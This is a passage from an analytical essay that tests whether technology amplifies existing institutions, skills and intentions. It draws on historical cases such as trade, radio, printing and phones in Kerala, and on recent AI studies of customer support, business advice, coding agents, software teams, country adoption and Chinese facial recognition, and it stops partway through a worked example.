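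This is close to Agre's model of an institution as a settlement between groups. Trade upset that settlement in England and the Netherlands. The population-weighted average score for limits on the ruler rose from 1.75 in 1500 to 4.00 in 1800 across the five trading countries, while in the rest of western Europe it fell from 1.99 to 1.90.

However, trade did not amplify the path these economies were already on. Before the sea routes opened, the five countries were growing no faster than their neighbours, and they were slightly less urban, at 10.1 percent in 1500 against 11.4 percent in the rest of western Europe. By 1850 they had reached 24.5 percent and the others 17 percent. A researcher would have accepted the thesis if they had taken limits on kings as the prior state, but rejected it if they had taken growth before 1500. The Atlantic case therefore supports the claim that institutions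 decide who gains, but counts against the claim that a technology speeds up whatever trend is already under way.

The evidence is also thinner than the number of countries suggests. Only five of them were Atlantic traders, so the interaction rests largely on two successes, Britain and the Netherlands, and three countries that did less well. Acemoglu and colleagues had to score early institutions themselves from a historical encyclopedia, already knowing which countries had prospered. They argue that the broad ranking is uncontroversial, but note that recent historians think earlier writers exaggerated the absolute power of the Spanish crown.

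### Radio under two governments

German radio allows a sharper comparison because the government that controlled it changed while the transmitters stayed in place. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by Maja Adena and four colleagues, compares districts with strong and weak reception. Reception depends on the distance to a transmitter and the hills in between, so it has little to do with local politics.

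From 1929, Germany's democratic government broadcast its own political news on the radio, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places that could receive it. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the broadcasts. Within weeks the effect reversed, and radio won votes for the Nazis in the last competitive election. Later, radio also helped the party recruit members, and antisemitic broadcasts led ordinary listeners to denounce Jews to the authorities.

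The effect of that propaganda depended on a place's history of antisemitism. Adena and colleagues traced this history through records of earlier antisemitism, including the pogroms that accompanied the Black Death in the fourteenth century. They found that Nazi radio was most effective where antisemitism had historically been strong, and that it made people less likely to act against Jews where antisemitism had been weak. This is a clear case of amplification, because the same broadcasts widened an existing difference between towns.

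The earlier result fits less easily. Before 1933 the strongest trend in German politics was the rise of the Nazi party, and radio slowed it. So radio magnified the intentions of whoever ran the stations, even against the trend. The idea that technology amplifies intent correctly predicts this effect in the Germany of 1930, while the idea that technology amplifies trends predicts the opposite.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

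Third-generation (3G) networks were the first to let people browse the web freely and watch videos on a phone. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020) matched data on the spread of these networks with Gallup interviews of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They divided the countries into 2,232 regions and compared regions that got coverage at different times.

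In the average region, 39 percent of people gained access to mobile broadband over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2021), a summary of the research, equates the overall loss of approval with the effect of a 2.2-point rise in unemployment.

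The average covers large differences between countries. Where the government censored the internet, 3G had no effect on approval, even though more households got online there too. Guriev and colleagues also ranked 104 countries by corruption, measured by how much space a series of regular country reports gave it, and split them into 13 groups of eight. In the cleanest group (Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), 3G raised approval of the government. The result holds when the next five countries are added, but adding the fourteenth, the United States, brings the effect to zero.

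As 3G spread, approval rose for the cleanest governments and generally fell for the rest, whether moderately or extremely corrupt. A supporter of the thesis can cite this pattern, but the losses did not grow steadily with corruption. Guriev and colleagues suggest that this is because people change their minds when news differs from what they expected. A scandal surprises citizens of a fairly clean country more than it surprises people who have long assumed the worst. Consistent with this, 3G strengthened the link between actual and perceived corruption more in the cleaner countries. By the interaction test's definition of "mainly", most of the effect on approval is common to nearly all countries, except the cleanest.

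On another measure, the study shows a levelling effect. Among countries with an uncensored internet, 3G reduced approval of the government most where the government controlled newspapers and television. Within countries, the drop was largest among rural people and those with less money and schooling. People who previously had the least independent news apparently learned the most from their phones. Toyama would expect the reverse if education and connections determined who benefits from a tool.

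Guriev and colleagues also examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. In the average region, a decade of 3G expansion reduced the governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points. It raised the share of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and that of left-wing populists by 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only learned that their governments were corrupt, any opposition party should have gained. Mobile internet seems to have favoured populist politics across countries with very different histories. Governing parties lost votes even where they were populist.

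The previous generation of phone networks, 2G, carried calls and text messages but hardly any internet. Guriev and colleagues found that the spread of 2G, if anything, went along with higher approval of governments. Yet Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei had found that 2G phones made protests more likely in Africa during economic downturns. The two results are compatible, because protest organisers are a small minority with strong reasons to look for political information and pass it on, and text messages were enough for them. 2G therefore amplified a motive that some people already had. Changing the opinions of people who had not been looking for politics took the web and video that came with 3G. The thesis gives little weight to network design, which accounts for this difference.

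### Computers in strong and weak schools

Toyama's version of the thesis applies most naturally to schools. In *Technology and Equity in Schooling* (2004), Mark Warschauer and colleagues compared high schools in richer and poorer parts of California and found about the same number of students per computer in both. The poorer schools had less dependable technical and teaching support, fewer students with a reliable computer at home, and more pressure to raise test scores. The same equipment therefore served different purposes. This resembles Toyama's imaginary contest between the academic and the farmer, but the study observed only a handful of schools and did not measure how much students learned.

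The One Laptop per Child project set out to give poor children cheap, sturdy laptops, and a trial in Peru tested whether the laptops improved learning. Julian Cristia and colleagues evaluated the project in about 320 rural primary schools, with a lottery deciding which schools got the machines. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18. After 15 months, pupils in the laptop schools did no better in mathematics or language than the others, although they did somewhat better on tests of general reasoning. Santiago Cueto and colleagues followed the programme's schools for ten years in *Laptops in the Long Run* and still found no academic gains. Teachers had made little use of the laptops in class.

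The Peru laptop trial, often cited as proof that technology cannot repair a weak school, was better designed than almost any other study in this literature, but it covered only weak schools. The lack of a gain could mean that laptops amplify existing teaching and these schools had very little to amplify, or that laptops help no one. Telling these explanations apart would require repeating the randomized trial in strong schools and finding a gain there. Together, Peru and California make amplification plausible in education because teachers' use of the computers was the weak point in both, but neither study estimated whether the computers' effect depended on the strength of the school.

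### Phones and fish in Kerala

The best-known evidence against Toyama's pessimism about inequality comes from the fishing coast of Kerala, in southern India. Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, surveyed fishermen in 15 beach markets, on average about 15 kilometres apart. Fishermen at sea could not find out the prices on shore, and they had time to visit only one market before it closed, so nearly everyone sold at their home market. At about 7:45 a.m. on 14 January 1997, 11 boats at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their sardines in the sea. At the nearest markets on either side, both within 15 kilometres, 27 buyers were about to leave without fish, and the price was almost 10 rupees a kilogram. An average boat that went to Badagara that day gave up as much as 3,400 rupees in profit, while the fuel to go elsewhere would have cost about 205 rupees.

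Phone companies then extended coverage along the coast in stages between 1997 and 2001, so Jensen could compare each stretch of coast with others that did not yet have phones or already had them. The signal reached 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea. Before phones, the standard deviation of prices across markets was 60 to 70 percent of the average price. Afterwards it was 15 percent or less. Fishermen had been throwing away 5 to 8 percent of the daily catch, and this waste disappeared. Their profits rose by about 8 percent on average, and the price to consumers fell by 4 percent.

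Larger boats bought most of the phones. Boats with a phone earned 184 rupees a day more than before, and boats without one earned 97 rupees more. The boats without phones gained because, on days when the local catch was heavy, the boats with phones took their fish elsewhere and left room in the home market. Whether this was amplification again depends on the measure. The gap in daily profits grew by 87 rupees, but the ratio fell if the boats with phones had previously earned more than about 1.9 times as much as the others. People who owned no phone and had no new skill were better off, which a theory based on each user's capacity does not predict.

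Toyama's reply is that the fishermen already knew how to fish, sail and bargain, and already wanted the best price, so the phone magnified an existing intention. This is true, but it defends only his claim that technology magnifies intent. The help to small boats is still at least a partial exception to his expectation that technology widens inequality.

Kerala was also a favourable place for phones to work, as Jensen acknowledges. Fish spoils within a day, so knowing the price immediately is very valuable. In some fishing communities, buyers lend fishermen money on condition that they sell only to the lender, which leaves them little use for a phone, but the fishermen in Jensen's survey reported no such ties. Bad roads can also make phones less useful on land, where moving goods may cost more than the seller would gain from a better price. The phones succeeded on a coast that already had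 many competing buyers and boats that could reach them, so the prior state mattered even here, although the conditions that mattered were trade and transport rather than the honesty of officials or the dedication of a charity.

Jensen also explains why village internet kiosks had done so much worse. Governments and charities set up the kiosks, often without knowing whether anyone needed them, whereas phone companies and fishermen both paid for something they expected to earn money from. In Kerala, the prospect of profit took the place of the devoted backer that Toyama's telecentres needed.

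### Television, print and ideas from elsewhere

Cable television appears to have changed what people in rural India wanted, which it should not have done if technology only magnifies the intentions people already have. In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) followed villages over three years, during which some got cable. Popular programmes showed city life, with women who had more schooling and worked outside the home. In the villages that got cable, women reported more independence and less acceptance of wife-beating, and fewer said they preferred sons. More girls enrolled in school, and women had fewer children, mainly by waiting longer between births. Some of these effects were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education. Attitudes in these villages moved much closer to those in the cities, so cable reduced the difference between town and country instead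 of amplifying it.

The result surprised specialists. According to 3ie's *The Power of TV*, they usually trace women's disadvantage in South Asia to deeply rooted patriarchal customs, and look to schooling, land rights, paid work and credit for a remedy. On that view, a few years of soap operas should have made little difference. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development projects, commissioned a replication because many researchers doubt that even sophisticated correlations can establish the effects of cable television. The doubt is reasonable, since nobody chose the villages by lottery, and a village where incomes and ambitions are rising may attract both a cable operator and new ideas about daughters. In *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones re-examined whether the benefits were causal. Jensen and Oster argue that the villages were not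 already on different paths. A simpler possibility is that women who watched city dramas learned which answers an interviewer would approve of, but the rise in girls' enrolment makes that less likely to be the full explanation.

The printing press could also bring in ideas from outside, and its record is much longer. Its first effects were conservative. In the 1450s, Johannes Gutenberg's workshop in Mainz printed the Church's indulgences, certificates that reduced the buyer's punishment for sins. The press amplified an existing practice by letting the Church issue far more of them. But in 1517 Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences, and printers spread the attack across Germany in weeks. Within two generations of adopting the press, the Church had lost much of northern Europe. Jared Rubin, in *Printing and Protestants* (2014), estimated that a city with a press by 1500 was at least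 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600.

Some rulers blocked or delayed the printing press. The Ottoman sultans did not authorise a press for Turkish books in Arabic script until 1727, although Jewish printers had been producing Hebrew books in Istanbul since about the 1490s. Historians dispute whether there was a formal ban, and the scribes and scholars who made their living from manuscripts had their own reasons to resist printing. Institutions determined how soon each society got the press, but they had much less control over how it then changed them. A theory that treats institutions as fixed would therefore leave out the most important effect of printing in Europe.

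### What can go wrong in reading these cases

Most of these cases are famous because something dramatic happened, so they are a poor sample. A market where phones arrived and prices stayed the same would probably not have become a famous case. A writer could support the thesis with Peru and the telecentres, or oppose it with Kerala and cable television, and describe the cases accurately either way. The best protection is to collect every case of some type before looking at the results, as Guriev and colleagues did by using all the countries with suitable data. It also helps to begin measuring before the technology arrives. Jensen's records from January 1997 show Kerala's markets without phones, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues had to reconstruct the institutions of 1500 with five centuries of hindsight.

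A second difficulty, which also arises in the interaction test, is that places do not receive a technology at random. Phone companies build first where customers can pay, printers settled in cities with trade and readers, and the owners of Kerala's larger boats bought phones because they had more fish to sell. To get around this, researchers look for something that affected the spread of the technology but should not otherwise have affected the outcome. Adena and colleagues used the terrain between a town and a transmitter. Rubin used a city's distance from Mainz, because the first printers spread out from there.

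Guriev and colleagues used lightning strikes to estimate how 3G affects approval of government. Lightning damages mobile equipment, so 3G spread more slowly in regions with frequent strikes, especially in poorer countries where companies could not afford protection. The estimates based on lightning confirmed that 3G lowers approval, but in the poorer half of countries the effect was about two and a half times as large as in the ordinary comparison. The most likely reason is that lightning slowed the spread of 3G mainly in less developed regions, where people knew less about their government to begin with. A method that removes one bias can therefore limit the result to places with a particular prior state, which is a serious restriction when testing a thesis about prior states.

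Governments may also censor the internet because they are already unpopular, which could distort the comparison between censored and open countries. Guriev and colleagues concluded that this would make the effect of internet censorship look smaller than it is. For control of the press, the bias could instead exaggerate the difference. So they repeated the analysis with a single fixed rating for each country, which later changes in approval could not alter, and got the same results.

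A study that covers too short a period can miss a technology's most important effects. Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether limits on rulers grew faster in the Atlantic trading countries than elsewhere. They found no difference they could distinguish from chance for 1600, 1700 or 1750, but a difference of about two points on their seven-point scale for 1800 and about three for 1850. Part of the delay arises because they weighted countries by population, so France, whose old monarchy fell only after 1789, counts for more than England, where Parliament won its contest with the crown a century earlier. Even so, someone who had studied these countries as a group in 1750 would have concluded that two and a half centuries of ocean trade had not affected their political institutions. Agre's downstream changes can easily take longer to appear than any study that a government or foundation would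 pay for would last.

Causes are harder to isolate over longer periods because more things change at once. Between 1500 and 1800 Europe also went through the Reformation, a long series of wars and a revolution in science. Acemoglu and colleagues checked religion, war, latitude and a Roman past as rival explanations, and none of them accounted for the pattern, but nobody can check every rival explanation over three centuries. Studies of a few years, such as those of Kerala and Peru, can isolate a cause fairly well but may miss its largest consequences. The null result in Peru after 15 months is good evidence about that period, but it took ten years of school records to show that the laptops were not merely slow to work.

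### Where amplification holds

In each case that favours the thesis, someone already in place controlled how people used the technology or who received the gain. This condition is more specific than having good or bad institutions. The Spanish crown held the trade monopoly, the German government ran the radio stations, and in the laptop schools teachers decided whether to use the machines in lessons. The technology's effects were therefore mostly limited to what these people wanted and knew how to do.

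In the other cases, the benefit or the message got past the people who might have stopped it. A fisherman with a small boat in Kerala got a better price for his fish without owning a phone, because the gain spread through the market. Village elders did not choose the plots of television serials. Bishops could commission printing but could not prevent a printer in the next principality from publishing Luther. The direction of change came from outside or spread without anyone's permission, so the local starting point mattered much less.

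The same technology can belong to either group, depending on whether such a gatekeeper exists. Mobile internet changed opinions in countries where it was uncensored but had no measurable effect on them where it was censored. Phones would probably have done little for Kerala's fishermen if moneylenders had owned the right to their catch. Before a technology arrives, it is more useful to ask who could block it or keep the proceeds, and what skill its users would have to supply themselves, than to ask whether a society is healthy in general, because a country with honest courts may still have a monopoly with that power and a badly governed one may have competitive markets.

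Gatekeepers also lose control. The Church and the English crown each had a strong position when a new technology arrived, and each eventually lost ground to people the technology had strengthened. The distinction is therefore more reliable for a technology's early years than for later ones. It also comes from cases whose outcomes were already known, the first of the traps above, so it should count as a hypothesis until somebody uses it to predict a new case.

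## Testing the claim on AI so far

The evidence on AI differs between workers, companies, countries and regimes. Among workers, assistants that suggest what to write have mostly narrowed gaps in performance, while open-ended advice and agents that carry out whole tasks seem to help people who already know the work more than those who don't. Software companies report amplification, but the evidence is weak. Rich countries use AI much more than poor ones, but it is not yet clear how that changes the income gap between them. In China, facial recognition has strengthened the state's ability to prevent protest.

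Nearly all of these studies measure whether people who were already good at a job gained more from AI than people who were bad at it. That is a fair test of Toyama's prediction that technology widens gaps, but it cannot show whether a company or country that was declining before AI now declines faster.

### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; final version 2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a large American software company, most of them in the Philippines. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT. It monitored each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The firm that built the assistant had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

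With the assistant, the average agent solved 15 percent more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth solved 36 percent more, going from about 1.4 to 1.9 an hour. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. Some of the improvement lasted even when the system crashed. During crashes, agents who had usually followed its suggestions still finished chats faster than before they had it, although crashes were rare and the estimates are noisy. Managers decided who got the assistant first, which could bias the comparison, but a small pilot with randomly chosen workers gave similar results.

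*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which used random assignment throughout. It covered 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job, about half of whom got an AI assistant for four weeks in January and February 2024. Customers rated the service from 1 to 5. The assistant raised the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth of agents by 0.81 points. The benefit was smaller for agents with higher prior ratings, and the ratings of the top fifth fell by 0.28 points. Luck cannot explain this pattern, because agents without the assistant had the same chance to recover from a bad month or slip back from a good one.

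About a quarter of the narrowing between the top and bottom fifths therefore came from the best agents getting worse. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several customers at once. Those who used it spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. Some of these estimates are only weakly significant, so the explanation is less certain than the decline itself.

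On average, customers were happier but came back with the same problem just as often, which customer ratings alone would not have shown. The assistant could improve how an agent diagnosed a problem and wrote to the customer, but it could not offer a refund that Alibaba's rules did not allow. This fits the pattern in earlier technologies, where whoever controlled the use of a tool limited its effects.

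Workers in one support centre tend to have similar schooling, so these experiments might not apply to society as a whole. For *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults with very different levels of education and gave them a business problem to solve. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. With AI, the difference was 0.139, about a quarter as large. The gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI, so the assistant had made up for a lack of skill without removing it.

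### Business advice in Kenya

The experiment that best fits the amplification thesis took place among small businesses in Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls, and the typical owner was 26 and had a college degree. Half the owners, chosen at random, got a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The others got a written business guide, which almost none of them mentioned when they later described what they had changed.

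The adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit, but it affected strong and weak businesses differently. According to the published version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10 percent worse because of the adviser, while those above the median may have done over 15 percent better. The loss is more certain than the gain, since the confidence interval for the strong businesses just included zero in the 2024 draft.

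Toyama's theory could explain such a split by differences in access, motivation or capacity. The lottery gave weak and strong owners the same access. Their motivation also looks similar, because both groups sent the adviser about the same number of messages. They also asked about the same topics, and Otis and colleagues could not train a model to tell the two groups apart by their questions or the advice they received.

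The owners received about 24 suggestions each on average and differed in which ones they used. Weaker owners were more likely to cut prices or buy advertising, which lose money unless they bring in enough new customers. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their own business, such as finding another source of electricity during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Otis and colleagues drew this explanation from the owners' own descriptions after seeing the main results, so it is plausible but still needs its own test. But the pattern resembles the difference in capacity between Toyama's academic and farmer.

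### Replacing a skill and complementing it

Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues offered an analogy in *Equalizer or amplifier* (December 2025) that may reconcile these results. A crane makes differences in strength almost irrelevant because it does the lifting, while a hammer amplifies them because a strong person can swing it harder and for longer. On this view, AI levels performance where it replaces a skill and amplifies differences where it complements one. Bigoni and colleagues present this as a research question and call the existing evidence "fragmentary and inconclusive". Most of the studies they review found levelling, but in one on chess, the stronger players learned more from AI.

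The analogy is useful only if we can tell in advance whether AI will replace a skill, as a crane does, or complement one, as a hammer does. Otherwise, a supporter can fit it to any result by saying that AI replaced a skill whenever the gap between users narrowed and complemented one whenever it widened. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI learning materials at a university, suggests two signs. In cases where the gap narrowed, the AI supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or worked on tasks where its output was reliably good. In cases where the gap widened or the AI did harm, users had to decide which output to accept.

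The second sign needs some refinement, because the support agents also decided which suggestions to accept, and those in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study followed only 38 percent. The important difference is probably how users fare when they accept suggestions they can't judge. Such users would usually have done well in customer support, but in Kenya, those who took the most obvious advice could lose money.

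An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the result. Suppose an assistant makes ten suggestions, and each good one adds 1 to a worker's output while each bad one subtracts 1. The novice follows all ten, while the expert rejects the bad ones but gains nothing from the good ones they already knew.

| Quality of the suggestions | Good ones the expert already knew | Novice's gain | Expert's gain |
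|---|---|---|---|
| 9 good, 1 bad | 7 | +8 | +2 |
| 4 good, 6 bad | 0 | −2 | +4 |

The top row resembles the customer support case, and the bottom row resembles the Kenya case. A researcher could therefore predict whether a new assistant will level or amplify before anyone uses it at work, by measuring how often its suggestions are right for the job and how much of their content experts already know.

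Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, divide skill more finely. In their model, AI tools replace the skill of carrying out a task, such as writing code once someone has decided what it should do. The ability to notice what could be started or improved always becomes more valuable, while the ability to choose the right action may or may not. In Kenya, the ability to choose seems to have become more valuable, since the owners' main difficulty was choosing among suggestions. But a better adviser could make the choice for them, and then weaker owners might benefit most.

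Time may matter too, although researchers disagree about how. Bigoni and colleagues expect tight deadlines to favour more able people, who can ask good questions and check answers quickly, and longer ones to let weaker users catch up. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, cite earlier research suggesting that AI levels performance when time is short and favours experts when it is unlimited. An experiment that varied only the deadline could settle this for a given task.

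Narrowing gaps in performance also may not narrow gaps in income. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on the company's wages or hiring, and they warn that a firm might respond to better novices by hiring more of them or by replacing them with AI. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that experiments usually give juniors and seniors the same task, whereas in a law firm the junior drafts memos and the partner looks after clients. If AI is better at drafting memos than at looking after clients, it can make a junior as good as a partner at drafting and still leave the junior worse off.

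### From suggestions to agents

An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. The user judges fewer suggestions but has to check a much larger finished product. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes an emerging argument that this makes supervision more important and knowledge of the field more valuable.

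Results from older coding tools mostly pointed toward levelling. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes three company experiments with 4,867 developers in which an AI assistant increased completed tasks by 26 percent, with the largest gains among less experienced developers. In another experiment, 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer on their own long-running projects when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025, although they had expected to be at least 20 percent faster. Much stronger tools have since replaced the ones used in these experiments.

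Ma and colleagues watched 20 professionals use a 2026 coding agent for half an hour on a task from a real hiring test for data scientists. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the data did not record who had left, a gap noted in the instructions. If a user simply handed over the task, the agent tended to invent a label for leaving, based on the same information it then used to predict that label. The resulting model was over 90 percent accurate but meaningless, because it was predicting labels the agent had made up.

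Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 made this mistake. Those who delegated more finished more of the task, but their work was also more likely to be invalid. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined what the agent did, but finished less. The agent might therefore appear to level performance if researchers measured completed work, but to favour experts if they measured valid work. A study of 20 people is too small to establish either conclusion, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The task also included a trap chosen to catch careless delegation, so it exaggerates how often such errors matter in ordinary work.

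Larger datasets show a similar advantage for experience, but they measure it less directly. The economist Suproteem Sarkar studied users of the programming tool Cursor after the company made an agent the default. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents*, a summary of the study, weekly code changes adopted by organisations rose by 39 percent compared with organisations that lacked access. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience, one standard deviation, accepted the agent's code 6 percent more often. Less experienced developers had accepted more code from earlier tools that completed a line as the user typed.

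Accepting code is a weak measure of benefit. Experienced developers may accept more because they give better instructions, or because they trust themselves to repair the code later. Schulz offers some evidence for better instructions in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Cursor's own account of the study, noting that experienced developers write more plans before they start coding.

*Who the Agent Rewards*, an online guide, reports figures from a June 2026 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The study covered coding sessions by about 235,000 people and rated each user's expertise in the task, regardless of job title. According to the guide, novices had a verified success rate of 15 percent, compared with 28 to 33 percent for everyone more skilled. These figures show that expertise still helps, but determining whether agents amplify it would require each group's success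 rate without the agent. Novices who could have completed almost none of these tasks alone may have gained more than experts who could already do many of them.

### Software teams

The idea that AI is an amplifier is especially popular in the software industry, largely because of DORA, a research programme at Google. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* that AI magnifies the strengths of high-performing organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones, based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative research. In the full text, Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), they attribute the greatest returns to good internal platforms, clear workflows and teams that agree on their aims. Without these, they argue, individual gains get lost in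 later stages of the work.

The survey relies on self-reports for all of this. In Google's *How are developers using AI* (2025), over 80 percent of respondents report that AI has made them more productive, and 59 percent that it has improved their code. Self-reports about AI can be badly wrong, as they were for the 16 developers who expected to be faster. They could also make AI look like an amplifier when it isn't. Someone who is happy at work may praise both the team and the AI, and someone who is unhappy may criticise both. The answers would then show AI helping good teams most, even if it helped all teams equally.

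The survey also came too late for the interaction test, which needs a measure of each team's strength from before it adopted AI and a group of similar teams without it. A single survey in June and July 2025, when at least nine in ten respondents already used AI, could provide neither. Google sells AI coding tools, and its conclusion suits a seller because it implies that a customer who gets poor results should fix the organisation and keep the tool. The conclusion may still be true, but Google's interest in it is a reason to want evidence from other sources.

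Records of what teams produce avoid the problem of self-reports. CircleCI, which runs automatic checks on software teams' code changes, analysed over 28 million sets of these checks for a 2026 report. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* reports that average throughput rose 59 percent in a year, with the gains heavily concentrated in the top 5 percent of teams. CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* (2026) says most teams are falling behind because they cannot test, combine and repair code as fast as they now write it.

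This looks like amplification, but the thesis holds only if the teams that were strongest before AI gained the most. A ranking by current output will place the fastest-growing teams near the top, including some that started out weak. A year-over-year rise also can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed, and CircleCI has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a remedy for slow testing.

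The software evidence is more convincing on uneven acceleration. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes data from over 10,000 developers, in which AI assistants were associated with 21 percent more completed tasks and 98 percent more accepted code changes, but the organisations delivered no more than before. Together, those figures imply about 64 percent more changes per task, and colleagues normally have to review each change. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, likewise reports that AI increases how much software teams release, often at the expense of its stability. Faros sells software for measuring developers' work, so it also has a commercial interest in the problem. But three organisations with different data describe the same bottleneck. A company's capacity for testing and review is also a more precise prior state to measure than whether it is "high-performing".

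### Rich and poor countries

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks the use of Claude around the world. In the January 2026 edition, which uses data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) finds that use remains very uneven between countries and closely follows income per person. Within the United States, however, states with low use are catching up so quickly that Anthropic expects use per person to be equal across the country in two to five years if the trend continues.

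In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age people. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of people, India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's was 0.2 times. It also found that 1 percent more income per person went with 0.7 percent more use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the income per person of another would use Claude about five times as much per person.

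Whether this widens the income gap depends on what each use is worth. If every use added the same number of dollars, the richer country would gain five times as much money, but it has ten times the income, so the poorer country would gain twice as much relative to its income. If each use saved an hour of work, and an hour was worth ten times as much in the richer country, the richer country would gain fifty times as much money and five times as much relative to its income. The adoption figures establish unequal access and use, which is one of Toyama's mechanisms, but they cannot show its effect on income because they are the same in both cases.

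The figures also cover only one company's product, and people in poorer countries may prefer free or local alternatives. Work is the product's most common use overall, but rates of coursework use are highest in the poorest countries and rates of personal use are highest in rich ones. If the coursework leads to real learning, some of the benefit to poorer countries will take years to appear.

People who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded 3 to 4 percentage points more often on comparable tasks than newer users, according to AI Native Landscape, a website that summarises the March 2026 index. If practice causes this, countries that start later will be behind in skill as well as access. But people who get poor results are more likely to stop using a product, so the remaining long-term users would succeed more often even if nobody had learned anything.

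The strongest warnings about countries are forecasts. *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), a report by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), argues that slow adoption and high vulnerability may together reverse a long period in which poorer countries were catching up. The warning is explicitly conditional, since UNDP's announcement of the report, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), says the gaps can grow "without strong policy action". Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, opens a presentation of the same argument, also titled *The Next Great Divergence*, with Thomas Edison's mistaken forecast that films would make books obsolete.

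Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) quantified a similar argument in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025). In their model of the world economy, a country's gains from AI depend on how much of its work AI can affect, how prepared it is and how easily it can get the technology. They estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. This result is useful for planning, but it is not evidence for the amplification thesis, because the model assumes that better-prepared countries gain more, which is most of what the thesis claims.

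### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, provides the best evidence on political regimes. It combines records of local protests in China with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. Local authorities bought more of this technology after unrest in their area, and the purchases appear to have helped suppress later protests. Protests are normally more likely in weather that makes it easier for people to gather, but this effect was weaker where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

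Facial recognition held back unrest where it was growing. In this case, the technology amplified what those in charge wanted, even against the trend, as German radio did before 1933.

Companies that won the regime's contracts also went on to develop more new software, for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. The regime's purchases therefore strengthened the AI industry, which in turn strengthened the regime. The interaction test treats a society's prior state as fixed, so researchers using it would miss this loop unless they repeated their measurements.

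Because *AI-tocracy* covers only one country, it cannot show whether facial recognition does less to discourage protest in a democracy. A second paper by the same four economists, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), compares buyers abroad. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Their imports of AI from the United States and of other advanced technology from China did not follow this pattern. Imports of Chinese surveillance AI coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions.

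That is good evidence that a government's situation affects whether it buys surveillance AI. It is weaker evidence about the AI's effects. A government that has decided to suppress its opponents may buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time, so the cameras could as easily be a symptom of the decline as a cause. Both papers also study facial recognition, which largely predates today's language models. A system that could read and summarise every message in a country would give a government much more power, while one that helped citizens organise might work against the government.

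### Why stronger systems could reverse the results

People often use these experiments to predict how AI will affect inequality as it improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, explains why such predictions are unreliable. In its model, a job consists of several tasks, and workers either do each task themselves or hand it to the AI. As the AI improves, inequality can fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. The outcome depends on how good the AI is compared with the workers and on whether workers who are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

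Suppose a job consists of drafting and checking, and a worker's output is the sum of their scores on the two. Ana scores 8 at drafting and 2 at checking, while Ben scores 3 and 5. The AI can only draft, and each of them uses it when it drafts better than they do.

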